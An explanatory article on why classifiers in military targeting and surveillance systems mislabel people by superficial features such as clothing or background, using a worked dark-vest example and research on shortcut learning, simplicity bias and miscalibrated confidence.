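# How targeting and surveillance systems misclassify people by superficial features in their training data

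## What does it mean to classify a person by a superficial feature?

Targeting systems help armed forces choose whom and what to attack. Surveillance systems help armies, intelligence agencies and police forces find and follow people. Many of both now contain a classifier, a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a phone record, to one of a set of labels, such as "person" or "no person", "rifle" or "no rifle", and "suspect" or "not a suspect". Developers usually train a modern classifier on many labeled examples instead of writing its rule themselves. The training procedure finds a rule that reproduces the labels.

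A classifier can use anything in its training data that helps to predict the label. Suppose that most of the fighters in a collection of photographs wear a certain kind of scarf, so the scarf helps the system pick them out. The scarf is a superficial feature because it is associated with the label in the training data but does not make a person a fighter. If a shepherd wears the same kind of scarf, the system may label him a fighter.

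### From labelled examples to new data

During training, the model produces an output for each example, and the training procedure compares that output with the example's label and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers measure the system's accuracy on examples they held out of training. If the accuracy is good enough, they deploy the system, and it processes data that nobody has labelled.

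The labeled examples used to train a model don't include the reasons for the labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) uses a standard example, in which a model sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the model can score well in training by labeling any bird with water behind it a waterbird. That rule fails on a landbird standing beside a lake.

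Steinmann and colleagues define a correlation as spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task as its designers intend it. A model that bases its decisions on a spurious correlation has learned a shortcut. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the intended task and cannot be determined from the data alone. For example, someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would treat the water as relevant and the shape of the beak as spurious.

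Some spurious correlations also exist outside the training data. Waterbirds do live near water, so a representative sample of the world's birds would contain that pattern. Other spurious correlations come from how people gathered the data. For example, if a photographer who signs his pictures took all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures, his signature would appear only on waterbird pictures. Models often rely on cues like these because they are easier to learn than the intended ones.

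The check on held-out examples may not catch a shortcut, because developers commonly take the training and test examples from the same collection. If every waterbird in that collection has water behind it, a classifier that relies on the water will still pass the test. It fails only when the data in use differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift. For weapons, that difference may be hard to avoid. UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out that development usually happens far from the theatre of operations, and that even a different soil composition could degrade a system's perception.

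### The tank story

People who warn about shortcuts in military systems often tell a story about tanks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published a well-known version in 1992. In the early days of neural networks, they wrote, the army photographed a wood without tanks and the same wood with tanks partly hidden behind the trees. A network learned to tell the two sets apart, even in pictures held back from training, but it failed completely on pictures the researchers took later in the same wood. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from one without them.

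The story is poorly documented. Gwern Branwen, who collected the known versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found no primary source for any of them, and they contradict each other on almost every detail. The tanks appear in the sunny pictures in some versions and in the cloudy ones in others. The cue that gives them away may be the sky, the angle of the shadows, the trees or how a laboratory developed the film. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. Jeff Kaufman notes in *Detecting Tanks* that the Dreyfus article calls the episode a "legend" and gives no source. Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year repeats the story in nearly the same words but omits the word "legend".

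The most likely source of the tank story is a remark from an audience member at a talk. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces an email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed to have made the remark. He wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network trained to detect tanks. At the end, he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He does not claim that anyone tested his suggestion.

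Branwen also traced a real project that fits the period, in which Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Their 1964 paper reports no such failure, and an earlier report from the same group describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the image. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Branwen concludes that the failure probably never happened, and that Fredkin's question came to be repeated as fact.

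That conclusion seems right, though it is partly a reconstruction. No document shows that Fredkin was listening to Kanal and Randall, and because the final reports were secret, the lack of a recorded failure is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Either way, the story is a parable and unsuitable to cite as a real case. Medical models provide better-documented examples. Steinmann and colleagues list some that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality when diagnosing pneumonia or dementia.

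Branwen goes further and argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers of modern image classifiers routinely even out brightness, train on altered copies of each picture and start from networks already trained on a million or more varied photographs. A classifier trained this way would have trouble relying on brightness alone. The argument is convincing for brightness but weaker for clothing or scenery, which are still in the picture after the brightness has changed. Branwen's wider claim, that biased datasets seldom ruin real systems, rests mostly on ordinary photographs of everyday things, where the thing to recognise is visible, as a tank would be. A photograph often doesn't show whether a man is a fighter.

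### What an image can and cannot show

Detecting a person, recognising an object and judging a person's status differ greatly in difficulty, but descriptions of military AI tend to conflate them.

Detecting a person means deciding whether an image shows a human being, and where. An analyst can check the answer by looking at the image, if it is clear enough.

Recognising an object means naming a thing, such as a rifle, a uniform or a vehicle. Much of the best-known military work on images, including the United States' Project Maven, is object recognition. The differences between objects can be small. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) shows a system picking out two medic trucks from a group of nearly identical trucks after a user has described the wanted class in ordinary language. This is hard, but the features that distinguish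 a medic truck are visible in the picture.

Whether a person is a fighter or a civilian depends on facts such as membership of an armed group and what the person has been doing. No single image contains these facts, so they have to be inferred from what the image does show. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of a system trained to treat groups of armed men as targets. In some cultures, men carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate. Uniforms make the inference easier, but in many current wars fighters do not wear them. A developer must then base the target profile, the description that the system matches people against, on assumptions about how hostile people behave. The same difficulty arises with some buildings. A temporary command centre is a military target because of what people do inside it, and a system built with little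 knowledge of local customs could mistake a religious gathering for one.

So a system's accuracy at recognizing objects is very little evidence of its accuracy at classifying people. Suppose 200 men in a valley carry rifles, and 20 of them are fighters. A rifle detector that never makes a mistake will find all 200. If the system, or the person reading its output, then treats every man with a rifle as a fighter, 180 of the 200 are false positives, people wrongly classified as targets.

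Status also causes problems earlier, when people label the training data. An annotator can confirm that a photograph shows a rifle, but one who labels a person "fighter" is usually repeating an earlier judgement by an intelligence officer or a soldier. If that judgement was wrong, the trained model will reproduce the mistake and be marked correct for it in testing.

### Shortcuts, proxy features and under-representation

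A system can mislabel a person for different reasons. One is that the model has learned a shortcut from a visual cue because of how developers gathered its training pictures. Suppose the pictures of fighters come from propaganda videos filmed in bare hills, and the pictures of civilians come from city streets. The model may learn to recognise hills, and then label a farmer working on a slope as a fighter.

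A proxy feature is a measurable feature used in place of something that can't be measured directly. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) mentions postcodes used in place of income, which is fairly harmless in many settings, and the harmful use of age, gender or race in place of combatant status. Bruun and Bo describe a hypothetical system whose designers assume that prepaid phone cards indicate an enemy. The system would also flag migrant workers, who use prepaid cards heavily. The designers chose this proxy deliberately, but a model can also learn one in training without anyone choosing it, and then a proxy is hard to distinguish from a shortcut. It is more useful to ask whether the data contain a better feature. A model that detects rifles by their surroundings could have learned the shape of a rifle instead, but one that infers membership of an armed group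 from phone habits may have no true sign of membership to learn.

Under-representation can cause misclassification without any misleading cue, because the training data hold too few examples of some kind of person or scene. *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, describes a demonstration by Google in which people drew shoes to train a classifier. Most drew plain shoes or trainers and a few drew high heels, and the trained system classed high heels as "not shoes". Bruun and Bo give the military example of a system that estimates how many civilians are near a target but fails to detect people in wheelchairs, because its training data contained hardly any. Those people would be missing from the estimate a commander uses to decide whether to attack.

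More data helps with some of these problems much more than others. If the training data include too few wheelchair users, developers can add pictures of them. If a classifier associates hills with fighters, more pictures from the same propaganda videos won't help; the developers need pictures of fighters in cities and farmers on slopes. Owning a prepaid card won't prove that someone belongs to an armed group, however many phone records are added. The alternatives are to find other evidence, drop the feature, or not give the task to a classifier. Blanchard and Bruun point out that even a dataset that correctly records which suspected terrorist cells an army has targeted in a region may be skewed, because the army watched some places more closely than others.

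Reports on military AI often call all of this "bias", but Blanchard and Bruun found no consensus on what the word means, either among experts or among the states that discuss these weapons. Some writers use it neutrally for any skew in how a system performs, while others reserve it for the unfair treatment of a group. UNIDIR uses it neutrally, to mean deviation from a standard, and advises identifying the type of bias before deciding whether and how to respond. That advice is sound, partly because defining bias only as unfairness would miss some serious errors. A classifier that took every man with a long tool in open country for a fighter might be wrong equally often for every ethnic group, and so pass a test of equal treatment while still mislabelling farmers.

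### Who acts on the error

How a wrong label affects a person depends on the system the classifier is connected to. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare two kinds of system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. A decision-support system gives information to the people who make decisions, for instance by filtering intelligence, forecasting troop movements or nominating targets.

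An autonomous weapon works only during the attack itself, whereas decision support can be used much earlier, when staff draw up lists of targets. Armed forces are reportedly already using it at that stage, according to Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 report. Such software may mark someone as a potential target because his daily pattern of life correlates with that of people already under suspicion. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) divides decision support into systems that process intelligence and systems that recommend targets, on the view that each brings its own difficulties.

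An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person accepts its output and acts on it. That human step is a real safeguard when the person has the time and information to question the output, but it can also introduce errors. UNIDIR gives the hypothetical example of a monitoring system that treats a score for how uncertain someone's identity is as the probability that he is a terrorist. Human review also catches some errors more easily than others, because a reviewer can question a name on a list but can't see on the screen the civilians whom the software failed to detect.

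The same weapon can operate with or without a human decision to engage. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it without the operator. Switching to auto-fire doesn't change the system's ability to recognise a target, but it removes the person who might have caught a mistake.

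## Why does training favour a superficial feature over the right one?

The error that a training procedure tries to reduce is usually the average loss. A loss function turns the gap between the model's output and the label into a number, which is close to zero when the model gave the right label a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. Averaged over all the examples, this gives

average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

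where n is the number of examples, x₁ is the first input, y₁ is its label, f(x₁) is the model's output for it and ℓ is the loss function.

Each term in the average loss contains an input, a label and an output, but nothing that represents the reason for the label. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe each example by its input, its label and a spurious attribute such as the background, and point out that the training procedure does not take the attribute into account. If the attribute correlates with the label and is fairly easy to learn, using it lowers the average loss, so the trained model will use it.

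### The dark vest

An invented example shows how far the arithmetic alone can lead a model astray. A developer has 1,000 images, of which 500 carry the label "fighter" and 500 the label "civilian". A dark vest appears in 475 of the fighter images and 25 of the civilian ones. A rifle is visible in 400 fighter images, and 50 civilian images show something that looks like one, such as a long tool. The developer hopes that the model will learn the rifle. (A rifle doesn't make a man a fighter either, but it has more to do with fighting than a vest does.)

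A rule that labels everyone in a dark vest a fighter gets 475 fighters and 475 civilians right, which is 95%. The rifle rule gets 400 fighters and 450 civilians right, which is 85%.

A model can also use both cues. Assume that the vest and the rifle-like object occur independently within each class. A vest is 19 times as common among fighters as among civilians (95% against 5%), so seeing one multiplies the odds of "fighter" by 19, and seeing none divides them by 19. A rifle-like object is 8 times as common among fighters (80% against 10%), so seeing one multiplies the odds by 8. Its absence is 4.5 times as common among civilians (90% against 20%), so seeing none divides the odds by 4.5. The classes are the same size, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A vest without a rifle-like object raises them to 19 ÷ 4.5, or about 4.2 to 1, a probability of 81%. A rifle-like object without a vest lowers them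 to 8 ÷ 19, or about 0.42 to 1, a probability of 30%.

| What the image shows | Expected fighter images | Expected civilian images | Model's output for "fighter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vest and rifle | 380 | 2.5 | 99% |
| Vest, no rifle | 95 | 22.5 | 81% |
| Rifle, no vest | 20 | 47.5 | 30% |
| Neither | 5 | 427.5 | 1% |

If the system labels anyone who scores above 50% as a fighter, the label depends only on the vest. The rifle changes the probability but never moves it across 50%, so this model labels every image the same way as the vest rule and has the same 95% accuracy.

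The vest also gives a lower average loss than the rifle. With the most common loss function, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, the best model that sees only the rifle has an average loss of about 0.42, the best that sees only the vest has 0.20, and the best that sees both has 0.14. A training procedure that worked perfectly would therefore produce a model that uses both cues, puts most of the weight on the vest, and outputs 30% for an armed man without a vest.

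Training favours the vest because relying on it makes the model more accurate on images like these. If a developer made the model ignore the vest, its accuracy on held-out images would fall from 95% to 85%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression models, in which relying on a spurious correlation can reduce error on new data of the same kind as the training data. This reliance increases error only when the data change, for instance when the system is used on a civilian population that wears dark vests.

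### When the easier feature is the worse one

In the vest example, the superficial feature is the better predictor, so any statistical method would pick it. Neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image classifiers, can also pick a weaker predictor over a stronger one if the weaker one is easier to learn, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity precisely enough to test. A feature is simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the two classes using that feature alone. In the paper's example, a classifier has to tell white swans from bears. One straight cut on colour separates the swans from every bear except polar bears, while shape could separate the two classes almost perfectly but needs a more complicated boundary.

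They then built artificial data in which one feature needed a single cut and all the others needed several. Each feature alone was enough to classify every example correctly. After training, scrambling all the complex features at once made no difference to the networks' performance, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to guessing. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks were able to learn the complex features. When the researchers removed the simple one from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples used the complex ones and classified everything correctly.

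In a further test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The networks again used only the simple one, and got about 95% of new examples right when they could have got all of them. A wide search over training settings did not help.

The same team made a version with pictures. Half of each image showed a handwritten zero or one, and the other half showed a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks learned the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell the vehicles apart without any digit.

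These datasets are extreme by design, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. Later work suggests that the result depends on the method. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same digit-and-vehicle images and reports networks that do respond to the vehicle. The technique used to find these networks treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features.

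*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. The researchers made datasets with two features, varied each property independently, and compared the trained networks with the best possible statistical rule for the same data. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. Purely linear models showed almost none of this bias. Adding a single nonlinear layer produced it, and adding more layers increased it.

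Size is one of the things that make a visual feature available. In one test, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, relied too heavily on the circle when it was larger, even when the square predicted the label better. They suggest this may be why classifiers so often use backgrounds, which cover more of a picture than the object in front.

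A vest usually covers more of an image than a rifle does. So even if the figures in the example were reversed, with the rifle right 95% of the time and the vest 85%, a network might put more weight on the vest than it should. This is an inference from circles and squares, and the size of the effect for vests and rifles would have to be measured.

### The order in which features are learned

Simplicity bias arises partly because networks learn some features faster than others. Each small training step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A feature that is easy to extract and shared by most of the examples gives a large, consistent reduction, so the weights connected to it grow first. By the time the model is using that feature, most examples have a low loss, which leaves less to gain from learning others.

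In the vest example, suppose a simple model adds up the evidence from the two cues and begins by giving every image a 50% probability of "fighter". The pull on a cue's weight is then the sum, over all the images that show the cue, of the label (1 for a fighter, 0 for a civilian) minus the model's output. This is 475 × 0.5 − 25 × 0.5 = 225 for the vest and 400 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 175 for the rifle, so the two start fairly close. Now suppose the model learns the vest first, and gives a 95% probability of "fighter" to everyone with a vest and 5% to everyone without. The pull on the rifle's weight falls to about 33, less than a fifth of what it was, because the model already classifies most of the armed fighters correctly from their vests.

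In this small model the rifle would still catch up eventually. Two pieces of research suggest that in a large network the early lead may last. Hermann and colleagues cite theoretical work by Pezeshki and colleagues on cases in which a network that minimises a standard loss learns only some of the predictive features. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation to how very wide networks train. In that approximation, the error belonging to each feature shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by a number called its eigenvalue. If one feature has ten times the eigenvalue of another, then by the time training has removed 90% of the first one's error, it has removed only about 21% of the second one's.

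Lim and colleagues show that when most training examples share a superficial feature, that feature gets a large eigenvalue, so the network learns it quickly. They also show that it keeps a larger influence on the output after training, provided that the examples within each group vary a good deal. Their proofs are for linear networks, which are much simpler than anything in use, but their tests on ResNet-18 agree with the theory. On two collections of real photographs, the rule the network had in effect learned was easier, by their measure, than the rule the labels were meant to teach.

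What counts as easy is less settled. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, cites evidence that networks first learn differences between class averages, then how pairs of measurements vary together, and only later more intricate patterns. It also raises the possibility that networks are biased towards frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that the most frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, happen to be simple. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers define simplicity in several ways that are not equivalent.

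*What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, shows that a feature can be simple for a network to learn without being coarse. They made artificial images in which one class differed from the others by its level of detail, and varied whether that class had broad, smooth patterns or very fine ones. Whichever it had, the networks learned to recognise that class first, even when only the finest detail set it apart. With photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the networks were quickest to learn zebras and hummingbirds, whose pictures have unusual amounts of detail. So a developer can't list the easy features in advance. The weave of a fabric could be one if people in only one class in the dataset wear it.

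### How strong the correlation has to be

A superficial feature does not need to match the label every time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model with one true feature, which always matches the label, and one spurious feature, which matches it in a fraction α of the examples. The spurious feature dominates when

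βₛ × (2α − 1) > β꜀

where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and the true feature in the input. If the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, then 2α − 1 is 0.9, and it dominates as soon as it is about 1.1 times as strong as the true one. At 75% it has to be twice as strong. At 50%, where it carries no information, no strength is enough. Experiments on artificial data built to the same assumptions showed the change in behaviour where the formula puts it.

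The amount of training data also affects which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a trained network as a way of compressing the labels. Each rule's total is the bits needed to describe it, plus the extra bits needed for every example because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 extra bits per image, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.1 extra bits per image. With 1,000 images, the shortcut needs fewer bits in total, 600 against 1,100. With 5,000 images, the better rule needs fewer, 1,500 against 2,600. The totals are equal at 2,250 images.

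Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to say whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. The digit's colour predicted the label, but less reliably than its shape did. Networks used colour when trained on few images and switched to shape when trained on many. The less reliable the colour was, the fewer images they needed to switch. Across all the set-ups, the correlation between the observed switching points and those the theory predicted was 0.976.

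In another set-up, more data made the problem worse. Each image of a digit carried a small watermark that revealed its source, and a network that learned all the watermarks could predict the label better than one that used the digit's shape. Memorising the watermarks was only worthwhile with many images, so as the dataset grew, the networks switched from the shape to the watermarks, which would be useless on images from a new source.

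Marty and colleagues treat features as entirely separate from one another, which real features seldom are. They also acknowledge that networks shift gradually from one feature to another. In the vest example, the vest is both easier to see and more predictive than the rifle, so on their account there is no break-even point, however many images the developer collects in the same proportions.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can harm a group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the model to learn.

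### Many models fit the same data

Suppose every fighter in the developer's images had both a vest and a rifle, and every civilian had neither. A model could identify fighters by the vest, by the rifle, by requiring both or by accepting either, and each rule would be perfect on those images and on any held-out set from the same collection. In use, the rules would give different results for every unarmed man in a vest and every armed man without one. Researchers call such a problem underspecified because the data and the objective do not determine a single model. Ye and colleagues note that this is common when data are limited, and that training then tends to produce one of the simplest models that fit the data.

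Networks trained from different starting points can learn the same shortcut. When Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks on their artificial data, the combined model still ignored every complex feature. Because the choice of feature isn't random, a developer can't rely on disagreements between models to reveal a shortcut, and agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

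Which feature a network relies on varies with its design and how it is trained. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added a small white patch to training images, in a different position for each class, and tested the models with and without the patches. They compared convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring regions, with vision transformers, which relate all parts of the image to each other, and with plain fully connected networks. On all four datasets, removing the patches reduced accuracy most for the transformers and least for the convolutional networks. Faster training, with larger steps, increased reliance on the patch in every design.

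This is thin evidence for choosing one design over another. It comes from a two-page student paper whose summary and results contradict each other on whether transformers do worse with or without information about the position of each part of the image. A white patch in a fixed place is also much easier to detect than any item of clothing.

The training algorithm also matters, but no algorithm is safer in general. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, with a newer one called Muon, on digits that carry a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with the standard method relied more on the digit than those trained with Muon. When it was bright, Muon gave the better result, because it learns strong and weak features at a more even pace. A developer choosing between the methods would need to know how prominent the superficial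 feature is, and so would already have to have found the problem. Wang and colleagues found that neither larger networks nor the usual ways of altering training pictures fully prevented shortcuts.

### Memorising the exceptions

The vest rule gets 50 of the 1,000 training images wrong, and the loss is highest on those images. They push a small model somewhat towards a better rule, but a large network can reduce their loss by memorising them instead.

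In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied networks so large that they fit every training example. The task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where most of the blond people were women. The largest networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly but were usually wrong about blond men they had not seen. They had learned a feature that worked for the majority, and fitted the exceptions using details peculiar to each picture.

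Sagawa and colleagues explain that training favours the solution with the fewest examples to memorise. The vest figures fit this. A network that uses the vest has to memorise 50 exceptions (25 fighters without vests and 25 civilians with them), while one that uses the rifle has to memorise 150 (100 fighters without a visible rifle and 50 civilians with something like one). Both score perfectly on the training data, but using the vest takes a third of the memorising. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear model. The size of the weights it needs grows with the number of exceptions if it uses the spurious feature, but with the total number of examples if it uses a noisy true one, and training tends towards small weights.

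Simulations supported the explanation. With 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of which followed the spurious correlation, large models misclassified about 55% of the worst-served group, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers removed the spurious feature or made the groups equal in size, large models were no longer worse than small ones.

In these comparisons, larger networks had higher error on the rare groups under a training procedure that gave those groups extra weight, so the results do not show that smaller models are generally safer. On the celebrity photographs, error in the worst-served group rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for large ones. When Sagawa and colleagues minimised the plain average loss instead, error in that group was above 50% at every size, while average error fell to 4.6% for the largest network. They also note that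 their simulations assume a spurious feature that is less noisy than the true one, as the vest is here, and that this may not always hold.

A perfect score on the training data therefore doesn't show whether a system relies on a shortcut. The system would label all 25 civilians in vests correctly but would probably mislabel the next civilian in a vest.

### How the skew enters military data

All of this depends on a superficial feature correlating with the label in the training set. Armed forces rarely publish their training sets, so what follows is inferred from how people gather such images and from better-documented civilian cases.

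Footage of fighters tends to come from the times and places in which an army was operating. A collection from one winter campaign in one valley will show fighters in heavy clothing, against snow and bare trees, under a low sun. If the civilian images were taken in summer in a town elsewhere, then coats, snow and long shadows all predict the label "fighter".

A training set can have many images but little variety. Thousands of frames may come from a handful of videos, and the frames of one video share their weather, background and people. Suppose that each class comes from four videos, and that some irrelevant trait, such as a paved road, has an even chance of appearing in each video. The probability that it appears in all four videos of one class and none of the other is 1 in 128. But a video has hundreds of traits, and if 200 of them varied independently, we would expect one or two to separate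 the classes perfectly by chance. Ye and colleagues list this kind of sampling noise, along with groups of unequal size, among the general sources of spurious correlations.

A model can learn to classify people by differences between the cameras that filmed them. Suppose the fighter images come from a drone's infrared sensor and most of the civilian images from ordinary cameras on the ground. The model could then use resolution, viewing angle and the marks left by video compression to identify the class, without using the person's appearance. Pneumonia models made the same kind of mistake when they relied on hospital identifiers, such as the metal tokens in X-rays that Ye and colleagues mention. In Marty and colleagues' experiment, models relied on watermarks in a similar way, and a larger dataset increased that reliance. Using several sensors does not cause this problem if each one has filmed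 both classes in similar proportions.

Analysts can also create the correlation when they label the images. If they assume that men in dark vests are fighters, they will label some civilians in vests as fighters, and vests will predict the labels better than they predict who is actually a fighter. Careful cleaning can have a similar effect. Suppose the analysts in the example removed the 25 images of civilians in dark vests as unreliable. The accuracy of the vest rule on the remaining 975 images would rise from 95% to 97.4%, and the training data would contain no civilians in dark vests.

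## Why can a wrong classification come with high confidence?

The vest model outputs 81% for "fighter" when it receives an image of an unarmed man in a dark vest, because about 81% of the people in its training images with a vest and no rifle had the label "fighter". This is the right probability for the man in front of the sensor only if he comes from a population with the same mix of fighters, civilians and vests. An operator could easily read it as a four-in-five chance that the man is a fighter even if that mix is different.

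### From scores to a percentage

A neural network's last layer produces a score for each label. The scores can be any numbers, so most classifiers convert them into percentages with a function called softmax. With two labels, the formula is

confidence in "fighter" = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)]

where z₁ is the score for "fighter" and z₂ the score for "civilian". With more labels, the denominator has a term for each. The results always add up to 100%.

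Softmax converts a classifier's scores into percentages that add up to 100%, using only the differences between the scores. Scores of 4 and 0 therefore give a confidence of 98%, and so do scores of −10 and −14. Two very low scores might indicate that the image fits neither label, but softmax discards that information. If the only labels are "fighter" and "civilian", a classifier that receives a picture of a goat has to divide 100% between them.

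Training determines what the percentages mean. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the standard loss is lowest on average when the outputs equal the true probability of each label given the input. Those are the probabilities in the population that supplied the training data, and the calculation includes no information about the place where an army later uses the model.

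### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

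ECE = (n₁/n) × |a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/n) × |a₂ − c₂| + … 

where n is the number of predictions, n₁ is the number in the first bin, a₁ is that bin's accuracy and c₁ is its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

The vest model outputs exactly the label frequencies of its training collection, so its expected calibration error (ECE) on new images from that collection would be close to zero. A developer could truthfully report that the model was 95% accurate and well calibrated.

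### The dark vest in use

Suppose an army uses the model to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. The fighters dress as they did in the training images, so 95 of them wear a dark vest. Of the 9,900 civilians, 30% (2,970 people) also wear one. At a 50% threshold, the model flags exactly the 3,065 people in vests, each with a stated confidence of 81% or more. Only 95 of them, or 3.1%, are fighters.

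Part of this comes from the base rate, the share of the observed population that belongs to the target class. Half of the training images showed fighters, but only 1% of these people are fighters. If civilians had still worn vests at the training rate of 5%, the model would have flagged 495 civilians along with the 95 fighters, so the change in base rate alone would have reduced the share of fighters among flagged people from 95% to 16.1%. The rest comes from a change in what civilians wear. More of them now wear vests, which reduces the share further to 3.1%.

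The same calculation in odds shows the size of each effect. In training, a vest made the odds 19 to 1 in favour of "fighter". When there is only 1 fighter for every 99 civilians, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 99, which is 99 times lower. If 30% of civilians also wear vests, a vest is only about 3.2 times as common among fighters as among civilians, and the odds fall by a further factor of 6, to about 3.2 to 99.

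The table compares the system's reported confidence with how often it is correct, assuming that rifles and objects that look like them are as common in each class as they were in training.

| What the image shows | People | Fighters among them | Stated confidence in "fighter" | Actual share of fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vest and rifle | 373 | 76 | 99% | 20% |
| Vest, no rifle | 2,692 | 19 | 81% | 0.7% |
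| Rifle, no vest | 697 | 4 | 30% | 0.6% |
| Neither | 6,238 | 1 | 1% | 0.02% |

If the army knows roughly how many fighters there are, it can correct for the base rate by dividing the odds in each output by 99. The 81% becomes 4% and the 99% becomes 61%, so the model flags only the 373 people who have both a vest and something like a rifle. This removes most of the false positives. But the correction doesn't account for civilians wearing vests more often than they did in the training data, so 61% is still too high. The true figure for these people is 20%.

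Overall figures can hide the problem. In the milder case, where civilians wear vests at the training rate, the model still classifies about 95% of the 10,000 people correctly, because most of them are civilians without vests. Its ECE, with each of the four outputs as a bin, is about 8%. Yet the model's average stated confidence for the people it flags is 85%, and only 16% of them are fighters. The flagged people make up just 6% of the population, so they have little effect on the overall figures. To find out whether the confidence is reliable for flagged people, a developer has to measure it separately for that group.

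### Overconfidence in earlier networks

The vest model's confidence is exactly right on familiar data, which makes it an ideal case. Guo and colleagues found that the confidence of 2017's networks was often wrong even on familiar data. They trained an early five-layer network and a 110-layer one to sort small photographs into 100 classes. The larger network was more accurate but usually overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for the smaller one.

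Guo and colleagues suggest that large networks become overconfident because, once they label nearly all their training images correctly, they can reduce the loss further only by pushing their confidence towards 100%. In one training run, the network's error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Deeper and wider networks had higher calibration error, though the researchers do not claim to have proved the cause.

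*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers pushes a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%, even though the resulting inputs are unlike anything in the training set. ReLUs are units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A network built from them divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's score changes linearly with the input. As the multiplier grows, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing, and softmax converts that growing gap into rising confidence.

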